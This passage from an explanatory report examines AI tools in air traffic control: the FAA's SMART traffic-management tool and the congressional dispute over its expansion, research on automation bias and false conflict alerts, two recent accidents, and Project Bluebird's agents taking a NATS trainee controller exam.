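A recommendation passes through several people before it affects a flight. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send recommendations to the national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to air traffic control facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for separation. The 1998 panel recommended a similar arrangement for risky tasks, with software doing much of the analysis and people making the decision.

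Having several reviewers helps only if the later ones can catch what the earlier ones miss. Local managers may know, for example, that a suggested route would send traffic into a sector that is already short of staff. But if all the reviewers rely on the same mistaken forecast, they may all approve a bad plan. Records of how often each group rejects a recommendation, and why, would help show whether the reviews work.

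The FAA credits SMART with helping to find new routes for 180 flights by 10 November, AVweb reports. On average, each flight took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel, for a total of about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons. The 180 flights amount to fewer than four a day, while the FAA coordinates up to 50,000 US flights a day, according to its *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)*. So few flights are weak evidence for a national system, though small numbers are natural in a limited trial.

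The averages also depend on an estimate of what the flights would have done otherwise. A quicker route for one flight can delay another, so a fair test would count the delays of all flights in the area, preferably on similar days with and without SMART.

### The dispute over SMART

On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend the tool until the agency had established that it was safe. According to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he said he had learned that controllers had not helped design SMART or received training before it arrived.

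The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, also said it had played no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not judge how the tool would affect controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. The union did not call SMART unsafe or untested in its statement, though the statement is sometimes presented as opposition. The same article reports that the main US airlines' trade association praised the project.

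On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. Their letter, from the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendations, especially when overworked. It asked some specific questions:

- Had the FAA completed and signed a formal safety risk assessment?
- How well did SMART work in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage?
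- Could controllers and traffic specialists override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and would anyone record this?
- What results would make the planned 90-day evaluation a success?

Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the GAO to audit the programme. They feared that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Hallucination usually means that a generative model has made something up. If SMART uses only predictive models, a bad forecast is more likely. If SMART underestimates a storm, its plan could send too many flights toward one sector and overload the controllers there, even though it never gives them an instruction. The questions about weather and poor data therefore matter more than the one about hallucination.

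The November expansion came 50 days into the 90-day evaluation. Twenty-four House Democrats criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" on 24 November and asked what evidence justified it. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. CNA reports that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers.

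In the same letter, the lawmakers mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. It lasted nearly five hours and disrupted travel for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb. That is a good reason to doubt that SMART caused the outage, but the lawmakers' question about what would happen if SMART itself failed is a separate one.

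Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has played down the technology as essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that people remain in charge. Davis reports that officials also said operational testing, training and assessments came before the national expansion. That statement answers the critics only in general terms, because it omits the test results and the amount of training people received.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended SMART more fully before a House subcommittee on 1 December. According to MeriTalk, he testified that SMART runs separately from the systems in control towers and en route centres, and that controllers keep their authority over separation. He said the FAA was still validating the tool with airlines, which could use it to find better routes for their flight plans. He said the agency had expanded SMART because companies and others in aviation wanted to try it on routes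 outside the Washington area.

Bedford gave the example of a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. Nineteen flights bound for Reagan National had to divert, and he said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm. This is a plausible use for the tool, but the example is hypothetical.

When Representative Hank Johnson asked what benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford did not name any. He mentioned a safety officer working on the project and SMART's separation from controllers' systems. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, was not satisfied with the assurance that controllers' procedures were unchanged. He said that if this were true, the unions should be confirming it, "but we are hearing the opposite".

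The FAA's best argument is that SMART is separate from controllers' systems, so a faulty recommendation cannot directly change an aircraft's clearance. But the FAA has also promised that SMART will reduce controllers' workload. If it can do that by improving the flow of traffic, its mistakes can also add to their workload, so controllers' experience of SMART matters even without a direct connection.

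The National Research Council's advice supports each side on a different point. SMART only makes recommendations, as the panel wanted. But the panel also advised the FAA to introduce new tools gradually, train people properly and involve users early, and the lawmakers' and union's complaints concern these points. Validating an advisory tool while people use it can be reasonable, provided someone decides beforehand what would count as failure. The original 90 days end on 20 December, and without published benchmarks the FAA could call almost any result a success.

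## Do controllers decide better with these tools, and what happens when the tools are wrong?

In experiments, controllers usually do better with a conflict aid that works. But when the aid misses a conflict, they are less likely to spot it than they would be without the aid. Whether a tool helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails and how well users can tell when it has.

### When the aid misses a conflict

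In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published two experiments with experienced controllers. The experiments simulated "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots would choose more of their own routes and share responsibility for separation. In the first experiment, a reliable conflict-detection aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was sometimes wrong, and controllers detected one particular conflict better when they worked manually.

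An aid can have this effect and still be worth using. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller working alone detects 95% of conflicts. With an aid, the controller deals with every conflict the aid finds but notices only half of those it misses. If the aid finds 98% of conflicts, the two together detect:

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 99%

If the aid finds only 80%, they detect:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 90%

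The controller is equally bad at catching both aids' mistakes, but the first aid helps and the second does harm. With these figures, an aid has to find more than 90% of conflicts to be better than no aid.

How much the automation does also affects how well people recover when it fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated traffic with one of two aids. The simpler aid highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same level, and the student had to judge whether the two would come too close. The other aid found conflicts and solved them by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Each aid handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

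Students with the simpler aid were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. They had been judging pairs of aircraft themselves throughout, while the others had mostly watched the software do it. This supports the 1998 advice of the National Research Council panel to automate information handling more fully than decisions.

Students also resolved fewer of the conflicts the aid missed when they were more tired or busier than usual. They caught more of these conflicts when they trusted the aid more than usual, but in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people slowed down as their trust rose. Together, these results don't show that controllers should simply trust their tools less.

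The students were not controllers, and they typically had eight aircraft to watch. They also knew that the aid could fail, and it failed in one conflict out of five. A controller whose aid fails once a year has much less reason to look for its mistakes, so the experiment may underestimate the problem.

### Why an accurate alert is usually false

An aid can also be wrong by warning of a conflict that does not exist. This happens often even with accurate software, because very few pairs of aircraft are in conflict. Suppose that one pair in 1,000 is, and that the software detects 99% of conflicts and gives a false alarm for 1% of the other pairs. Out of 100,000 pairs:

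| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not in conflict | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The share of alerts that are true is:

99 ÷ 1,098 ≈ 9%

The software classifies 99% of aircraft pairs correctly, but ten out of 11 alerts are false. If one pair in 100 were in conflict, instead of one in 1,000, about half the alerts would be correct, because there would be ten times as many true alerts and almost the same number of false ones.

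Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the software issues an alert, but it will then miss more conflicts or warn of them later. If this cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and detection to 90%, about 47% of alerts would be true, but the software would miss ten of every 100 conflicts instead of one.

A missed conflict is hard to catch because a controller who assumes that no alert means no conflict will almost always be right. In the "no alert" column, only one of the 98,902 pairs is in conflict.

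### Do false alerts make controllers ignore true ones?

Controllers who hear many false alerts may stop responding to them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this "cry wolf" effect in recorded data from US en route centres. They used aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts to work out whether each alert was true and whether the controller had changed an aircraft's path.

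Of these alerts, 45% were false (range 28% to 58%), a much smaller share than in the example above. If one pair in 1,000 were in conflict and the software detected 99% of conflicts, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08% to match that 45%.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. In many cases the controller had changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), also found that centres with more false alerts did not have more losses of separation.

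This is better evidence than a laboratory study could give, because the controllers were doing their normal work. But the data came from only five facilities, which is few for comparing facilities. The results also depend on controllers being able to judge an alert for themselves by looking at the screen. When a conflict was hard to picture, they relied more on the system to warn them and were less likely to act on its alerts. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the alert software, but suggested modifying the system to deal with these conflicts.

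Even a true alert can be a nuisance if the controller is already dealing with the problem. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in US en route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates on how long each alert lasted and whether and when the controller responded.

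Some systems produce a much higher share of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. Expert reviewers judged 313 of the 315 alerts to be false. The American results offer little reassurance about a system like that, because the American controllers could learn from experience that an alert was about as likely to be true as false. Controllers in West Africa would learn that it was almost certainly false.

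### Route advice for traffic planners

Traffic flow managers use tools, such as SMART, that recommend routes. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) describes an FAA test of how people use such advice. Sixteen FAA staff with no experience of the job had four minutes to move five flights away from a storm. Each flight had six open routes, and participants earned points for choosing routes with mild weather, little traffic and short delays. At the same time, they had to watch for overloaded sectors and deal with messages.

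In most rounds a tool recommended either one route or three. When it was reliable, a single recommendation was the best route for four of the five flights. When it was unreliable, it recommended only the second or third best. Half the participants learned in advance when to expect good advice, which depended on the direction of the flights and on which of two algorithms the tool used.

Participants scored higher with the reliable tool. Poor advice did less damage when participants had few other tasks, because they had time to examine other routes. Knowing when to trust the tool made no difference in quiet rounds but improved scores in busy ones. A single recommendation worked better than three when the tool was reliable, probably because participants with three routes still had to find the best one.

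These findings are a problem for designers, since people most want a recommendation when they have the least time to check it. They also suggest a partial solution, which is to teach users the specific conditions in which a tool does badly. A general warning that it is "80% reliable" may be worse than useless. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2002 laboratory study by Douglas Wiegmann in which some people responded to such a figure by agreeing with the aid about 80% of the time. If there are two possible answers and a person picks at random which advice to reject, the share of correct answers is:

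0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Simply accepting all the advice would give 80%. To do better than that, the person needs some way to tell which advice is wrong.

The experiment was more forgiving than the real job would be. After every round, participants saw the score of each route and could compare their choices with the tool's, whereas a real planner never finds out how the rejected routes would have turned out. The tool's bad advice was also fairly mild, since even the third-best of the six routes was safe to fly.

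In a follow-up reported in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, Woroch and Zingale (2019) trained eight more novices with slides alone and compared them with eight who had also practised on the software. The hands-on group did better in their first practice round but not in the main task. With only eight people in each group, a moderate benefit could easily go undetected, so this is weak evidence against practice. Woroch and Zingale point out that the first impression may still matter, because people who find a tool difficult at first may stop using it.

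### Advice in the controller's own style

Controllers often solve the same conflict differently. One may turn the aircraft on the left and leave 6 miles between the two, while another turns the one on the right and leaves 10. Researchers have therefore tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own habits.

In an early trial, Brian Hilburn and colleagues recorded 16 controllers solving conflicts, then showed them disguised replays of their own solutions, presented as a computer's advice. Controllers accepted this advice more often and faster than other advice, but still rejected it in 25% of cases, according to the follow-up paper *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying*. Some may have distrusted the advice because they thought it came from a machine, and others may have changed their minds.

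MAHALO, a European project, tried to separate the effect of matching a controller's style from the effect of explaining the advice. The trials appear in Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the results cover 32 of them. Each first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Several weeks later they supervised software that handled routine tasks and suggested a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The suggestions came in three kinds:

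- personal, based on how that controller had solved the conflict before
- group, based on how the controllers in the trial tended to solve it
- optimised, calculated to keep the aircraft apart with little extra distance, without using controllers' solutions

The amount of explanation also varied. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the third added a sentence giving the software's target distance. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts.

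The results for the first conflict were opposite in the two countries. The table shows the average change, in nautical miles, that controllers made to the software's proposed separation. A smaller change means they followed the advice more closely.

| | Personal | Group | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

Italian controllers also agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice. In Sweden, controllers rated the optimised advice lowest in the second conflict.

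Westin and colleagues think this happened because the optimised advice differed between the trials. In Italy it came early and was meant to keep the aircraft about 7 miles apart, while in Sweden it came later than most controllers would have acted and was meant to keep them more than 10 miles apart. The personal advice was also less tailored than the researchers had intended. They did not have enough data to train a separate machine learning model for each controller, so they based the advice on patterns in six solutions to each conflict. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, so there was often no clear habit to copy.

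Explanations did not make controllers more willing to accept the advice overall, and sometimes seemed to make them less willing. Controllers who preferred about the same separation as the software tended to respond as well or better with more explanation, while those who preferred a different separation tended to change the advice more. This is reasonable, because a good explanation should help a controller reject advice that does not suit the situation.

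The evidence for this pattern is not strong. With seven measures, three displays and two conflicts in each of two countries, there were 84 possible comparisons between the two groups of controllers. About four would be significant by chance. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, one of which goes against the pattern.

Another European project, ARTIMATION, tested explanations with 11 controllers and ten students. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, report that the experts were less optimistic than the students that pictures explaining a solution would improve performance. Drawing on both projects, they recommend that software:

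- give advice before the controller has decided what to do
- let controllers set the separation they prefer
- explain itself mainly when it disagrees with the controller, and when there is time to read the explanation

They also conclude that advice brought the greatest benefits when it closely matched the controller's style and came with little explanation. The MAHALO results don't fully support this conclusion, given what happened in Italy.

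Neither finding shows that controllers made better decisions. All three kinds of MAHALO advice were attempts at a workable solution, so the trials measured whether controllers would accept advice, not whether they would catch a dangerous suggestion. If the software copies a controller's style, the controller may accept its mistakes more readily because they will look familiar.

A newer European project, JARVIS, has a design that could answer a different question. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes three days of tests in which eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, worked with:

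- a tool that detected conflicts but gave no advice
- the same tool with advice from AI trained on real controllers' decisions
- the same tool with advice based on expert judgement

Comparing the two kinds of advice could show whether machine learning adds anything to rules that experts write. The organisers said it was too early to give even provisional results. With eight participants, the test would probably detect only a large difference.

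### How controllers check their tools

Laboratory participants usually use a tool for only a few hours, while controllers use theirs for years and discuss its faults with colleagues. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers. They found that controllers have learned to recognise "edge cases" in which they should check what their conflict detection tools show, rather than simply following them.

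Controllers learn these cases from experience and from each other. Knowing how a tool works also helps, for example that its predictions depend on the clearances controllers have issued. When in doubt, controllers compare one tool with another, and they are trained never to base a decision on a tool alone.

Procter and Rouncefield compare this with how controllers treat one another. Controllers may take shortcuts and leave some coordination unspoken with an experienced colleague whose style they know, but they are more formal and state their intentions explicitly with someone newly qualified. They work in regular teams, called watches, partly so that they can get to know how their colleagues work.

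This plausibly explains why frequent false alerts did not stop American controllers from responding to true ones. It also fits CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, which reports that the MAHALO controllers were open to using the software but reluctant to act on its advice without inspecting it first.

But the study describes good practice without measuring how often it works. Procter and Rouncefield do not say how many people they interviewed or how many tool errors the controllers caught or missed. Controllers can learn where a tool is weak only if it behaves consistently. A software change could fix some edge cases and introduce others that nobody on the watch has seen. If the tool uses machine learning, it may also be harder to predict where it will fail from how it was built.

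Checking a tool also takes skill, because the controller must be able to judge the traffic without it. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to remain qualified for a sector. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the FAA, covers AI that generates alerts, helps diagnose faults or recommends plans. Procter and Rouncefield cite it among the studies warning that controllers could lose skills if their job becomes purely supervisory. They suggest rotating roles, continued hands-on work and training in the limits of each system.

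### Alerts before two collisions

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people (Fortune, 2025). The conflict alert in the control tower worked. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the controller asked the helicopter crew about 20 seconds before the collision whether they had the jet in sight, and the alert is audible in the background of that radio call. He then told them to pass behind the jet.

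The crew had already said that they could see the jet and had asked to keep clear of it themselves, which is called visual separation, and the controller had approved. An alert in these circumstances could mean that the crew were about to pass close by as planned, or that they had lost sight of the jet or were looking at another aircraft. The controller responded with a question and an instruction that suited a planned close pass. Only an immediate turn or climb would have been suitable if the crew were not watching the jet.

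Close encounters were also common there. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, on which a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Not all of them would have set off an alert, but a controller at this airport would have had many chances to see aircraft pass close together without harm. In its final findings in 2026, the NTSB criticised the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation and the position of the helicopter route, problems that a louder alert would not have fixed.

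On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross the runway, killing both pilots. The controller had told the truck to stop, but too late. LaGuardia has a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and should warn the tower of a likely collision, but it gave no alert. The NTSB said the system could not form a reliable track because several vehicles were close together near the runway. The fire truck had no transponder to identify it.

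The two accidents call for different remedies. In Washington, the controller needed to know whether the helicopter crew were looking at the right aircraft, which no conflict alert could show. At LaGuardia, transponders on the vehicles would have given the software better data. Until it has such data, controllers need to know that it may not reliably track a group of vehicles near a runway, because on their screens a missed track can look the same as a clear runway.

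### When flight planning went back to manual work

On 28 August 2023, a failure at NATS stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in the UK. Controllers could still see aircraft and talk to pilots, but the system that supplied details of upcoming flights had shut down. An independent review for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority found that the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

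The cause was one valid flight plan. Its route included two points with the same name thousands of miles apart, one in France and one in the United States. The software had to extract the part of the route that crossed British airspace. While looking for the point where the flight would leave the UK, it matched the wrong one, which produced an impossible route. It then stopped to avoid sending controllers false information. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and also stopped, so both systems had failed within about 20 seconds.

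Stopping was safer than giving controllers a false route, which they might have had no reason to question. But the software stopped processing all flight plans when it needed to reject only one. A backup that runs the same software protects against a hardware failure but not a fault in the program.

NATS had about four hours of flight data stored, which gave engineers time to look for the fault before controllers ran short of information. They did not fix it in time, so staff had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour. This was far too slow for a late-summer bank holiday, so NATS sharply limited the number of flights to maintain safety. Manual work was a safe fallback only because most of the aircraft were still on the ground and could wait there. A controller whose conflict tool fails with 20 aircraft in the sector has to separate them all by hand immediately.

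## Could software control the traffic while a controller supervises?

If software were instructing aircraft in flight and failed, someone would have to take over immediately, because those aircraft could not wait on the ground as most aircraft did during the NATS failure of 2023. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues reported that no system in operation made controllers' decisions for them.

The best-documented attempt to build such software is Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI. The project develops agents, which are programs that choose and issue instructions on their own. Its most successful agent so far passed three of the four parts of a trainee controller's first simulator exam but failed the part on safety.

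### A simulated copy of the airspace

Bluebird's agents practise in a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the high-altitude airspace that controllers at the London Area Control Centre manage. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. An experimenter chooses one or more of the twin's 32 sectors for the agent to control. Aircraft outside those sectors follow their recorded paths, and once one enters, the software simulates how it responds to the agent's instructions.

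The agent faces some of the same uncertainty as a controller. It receives a wind forecast but not the actual wind in the simulation, and simulated pilots can take time to respond. Aircraft of the same type also climb and descend at different rates. The twin estimates these rates by adjusting a standard physical model to fit past flights.

In a test on one week of real traffic, this adjustment reduced the average error in the predicted descent rate of Boeing 737-800s from 1,009 to 566 feet per minute. An error of 566 feet per minute would still put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height after two minutes, so an agent that relied on a single prediction could lose the whole 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

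The twin can run one sector at about 50 times normal speed, so an agent can get 1,000 hours of practice in 20 hours. It covers the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form, and researchers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand. In autumn 2025, NATS also used a platform based on the technology to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026).

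### An exam for trainee controllers

Carvell and colleagues argue that academic researchers often simplify air traffic control to suit their techniques, so good results are weak evidence that a system could do the real job. They therefore test software agents with the exam from NATS' five-month basic course. An agent can practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, but its developers do not see the three exam exercises in advance.

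Each exam exercise lasts 30 minutes. An instructor watches and grades the agent on safety, planning, coordination with other sectors, and "controlling", which includes accurate turns and well-timed climbs. A separate assessor reads the instructors' reports and rates each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent needs a satisfactory rating in all four. Human trainees are also graded on radio communication and on human factors such as resilience after a mistake, but the agents are not.

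To check the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The instructors were about as consistent with each other on the agents' runs as on the trainees'. The average correlation between their scores was a moderate 0.59, so a different instructor might have graded a run somewhat differently.

### How Hawk and Falcon choose clearances

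Hawk follows rules that its developers took from interviews with experts and from training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft safe and resolves conflicts. Another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. If two aircraft need to exchange levels, for example, Hawk can turn both so that one can climb while the other descends, with enough distance between them. It does not plan beyond the next clearance.

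Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points, with a level at each. It generates many variations, scores them for safety and efficiency, and uses the better ones to guide the next batch. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first looks for its most efficient path. It then finds the aircraft that could get in the way, and any others that could affect those, and adjusts all their plans together.

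Both agents took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August. Counting a satisfactory rating as a pass, Carvell and colleagues report these results:

| Agent and exam | Planning | Coordination | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Falcon passed coordination because its developers required its plans to meet the agreed exit from the sector. But it tended to choose highly efficient paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach, which lowered its score for controlling. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their agreed exit levels. Its developers then changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right level.

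Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, blamed one agent's failure in the first round on a lack of processing power. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation companies, he said the developers had limited how far ahead the agent, which he did not name, could plan so that it could keep up with the exam. Faster computing may well help that agent, but Hawk improved because its developers changed its rules.

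Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as close to a passing grade. Hawk came close in the number of areas it passed, but safety is the core of the job, and the result covers only the first stage of a controller's training.

### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring they stay apart

Falcon in January and Hawk in August both failed on safety, although neither lost separation. The course also requires controllers to *ensure* separation, so that it does not depend on a further instruction. Hawk's assessor recorded six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, after which Hawk issued headings to correct it.

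Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 36,000. Another is level at 33,000 feet on a crossing track, and the two will come within 5 miles of each other in two and a half minutes. An agent predicts that the first aircraft will climb at 2,000 feet per minute and clears it all the way up. By the time the aircraft are close, the first should be at:

30,000 + 2.5 × 2,000 = 35,000 feet

That is 2,000 feet above the other, so they remain separated. But if the aircraft climbs at only 1,500 feet per minute, it will be at:

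30,000 + 2.5 × 1,500 = 33,750 feet

Unless someone has noticed and intervened, the two aircraft are now 750 feet apart and have lost separation. To ensure separation, a controller would clear the first aircraft to 32,000 feet and wait until the two had passed each other before allowing the rest of the climb. This is safe at any rate of climb, even if the agent stops working.

A program that only counts losses of separation will give both clearances a perfect score if the aircraft happens to climb at 2,000 feet per minute, but an instructor can see that the first clearance depended on luck.

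### Mallard: testing a clearance before issuing it

A newer Bluebird agent, Mallard, deals with this problem directly by simulating what would happen if radio contact were lost. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, designed it for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed lanes using satellite navigation. Each route has a central lane and another 3.5 nautical miles to either side. Since aircraft should stay within 1 mile of their lane, two aircraft in the outer lanes are always at least this far apart:

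7 − 1 − 1 = 5 nautical miles

Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It makes the most efficient plan for each aircraft, ignoring the others.
2. It simulates up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind and pilots' response times. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives an instruction.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and tries a ranked list of solutions, such as moving both aircraft to outer lanes, or sending one lower.
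4. It simulates the whole sector again, in case the solution has created a new conflict. If so, it tries to solve that too, or goes back and tries something else.
5. It accepts the first plan that keeps every aircraft safe, and issues each clearance when the aircraft reach the right positions.

Mallard ties many of its instructions to positions instead of times. For example, it might return an aircraft to its route once the aircraft has passed another, so the plan still works if the wind delays them.

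Mallard makes at most three successive changes to a plan before it goes back and tries a different combination. If it runs out of combinations without finding a safe plan, it sends the two conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. The controller would then have to take over the hardest traffic, perhaps after a long period of doing very little. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in industrial plants.

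Controllers who went through examples found Mallard's reasoning broadly familiar, and Mallard resolved conflicts in a few simple scenarios. Kent and colleagues had not yet tested it on the full exam. Mallard uses the digital twin to check its plans, so a test inside the same twin is unlikely to reveal errors in how the twin models aircraft. The design also assumes normal conditions, so a human or a different tool would have to take over if a large storm forced aircraft out of their lanes.

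### Has any agent worked with live traffic?

In an early trial, an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled recorded traffic in the sector above. The partners then planned a "shadow" trial for 2026. Karp and Iannotta explain in *Aerospace America* that the agent would receive live data from the control centre but send instructions only to simulated aircraft, so it could not affect a real flight. Researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

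It is unclear whether this trial has taken place. Keane, Pepper and colleagues still described the trial as an aim in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (January 2026), and said that the twin's ability to handle live data was under development. In the same month, Pepper and colleagues wrote as if the live feed already worked. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) mentions two prizes for Bluebird but no trial.

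Even a successful shadow trial would leave some doubt. Once the agent gives an instruction that the real controller did not, researchers can no longer use the real aircraft's flight to see what would have happened next and have to rely on the simulation.

Bluebird researchers have made more use of live data in a forecasting tool, which does not control aircraft. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (Henderson, De Ath and Pepper, 2026) describes how the tool forecasts the number of pairs of aircraft in a London sector that will need a controller's attention, up to 45 minutes ahead. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual number, compared with 0.55 for a standard forecast of traffic volume. A supervisor could use these forecasts to decide when to divide a sector between two controllers.

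As of January 2026, Eurocontrol was still developing its rule-based prototype, ARGOS, and had not put it into operation. Carvell and colleagues give no test results for ARGOS, so it is unclear whether it would do better than Hawk on the trainee exam.

### Software that proposes and software that acts

Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways controllers might work with an agent. The agent could recommend clearances for the controller to accept or reject, or it could control the sector while the controller supervises and steps in when necessary.

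The risky climb to 36,000 feet shows the difference. If the software only proposes it, the aircraft stays safely at 30,000 feet while the controller thinks. If the software issues the clearance itself, the aircraft starts to climb. At 1,500 feet per minute, it will reach 32,000 feet, the highest level that is still 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, after:

2,000 ÷ 1,500 = 1.33 minutes = 80 seconds

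If it takes 20 seconds for the controller to give a new instruction and the pilot to level off, the controller has 60 seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do. After that, the controller would probably have to turn one of the aircraft.

| | Software proposes | Software acts |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller must notice | A bad suggestion, or a conflict with no suggestion | A bad instruction that a pilot is already following, or a conflict the software has missed |
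| If the controller does nothing | Aircraft keep their existing clearances | Aircraft follow the software's instructions |
| Time to stop the risky climb | No deadline, because the climb has not begun | About 60 seconds |

Software that sends instructions itself can sometimes be safer than software that only proposes them. If two aircraft are already heading toward each other, it could turn one of them while a busy controller was still reading a suggestion. The software could also display each instruction for a minute before sending it, which would give the supervisor more time. But a controller who carefully checked every instruction might save little work.

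A supervisor also has more time if the software ensures separation. If the agent had cleared the aircraft only to 32,000 feet, the supervisor could have looked away for several minutes without any danger from that climb. Hawk's remaining weakness is especially serious for a supervised agent because it creates situations that are safe only if someone, or something, keeps paying attention.

Controllers may notice a bad decision more easily when the display shows what the agent is doing. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon in a simulator and comment aloud. The display marked the aircraft that affected each decision and, for Falcon, the planned paths.

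The controllers could often work out what had gone wrong. In one case Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the faster one was gaining at only 12 knots, so a 10-mile gap would take 25 minutes to shrink to 5 miles. In another case they could not understand why Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when it could have returned to its own route. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but harder to interpret, and they often judged that both agents' work fell short of good controlling.

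These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part. The controllers were looking for mistakes and talking about what they saw, which probably kept them alert. A controller supervising a reliable agent through a quiet shift would be more like a pilot watching an autopilot, and people watching for rare events tend to miss them.

Kent and colleagues intend Mallard to support controllers, not replace them. They propose that it show planned paths and clearances for the controller to review and issue, and give its detailed reasoning on request. If an agent controlled the sector itself, the British regulator would also face the question of whether hours spent supervising it should count toward the 14 hours of controlling that controllers need each month.

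### What regulators ask of AI

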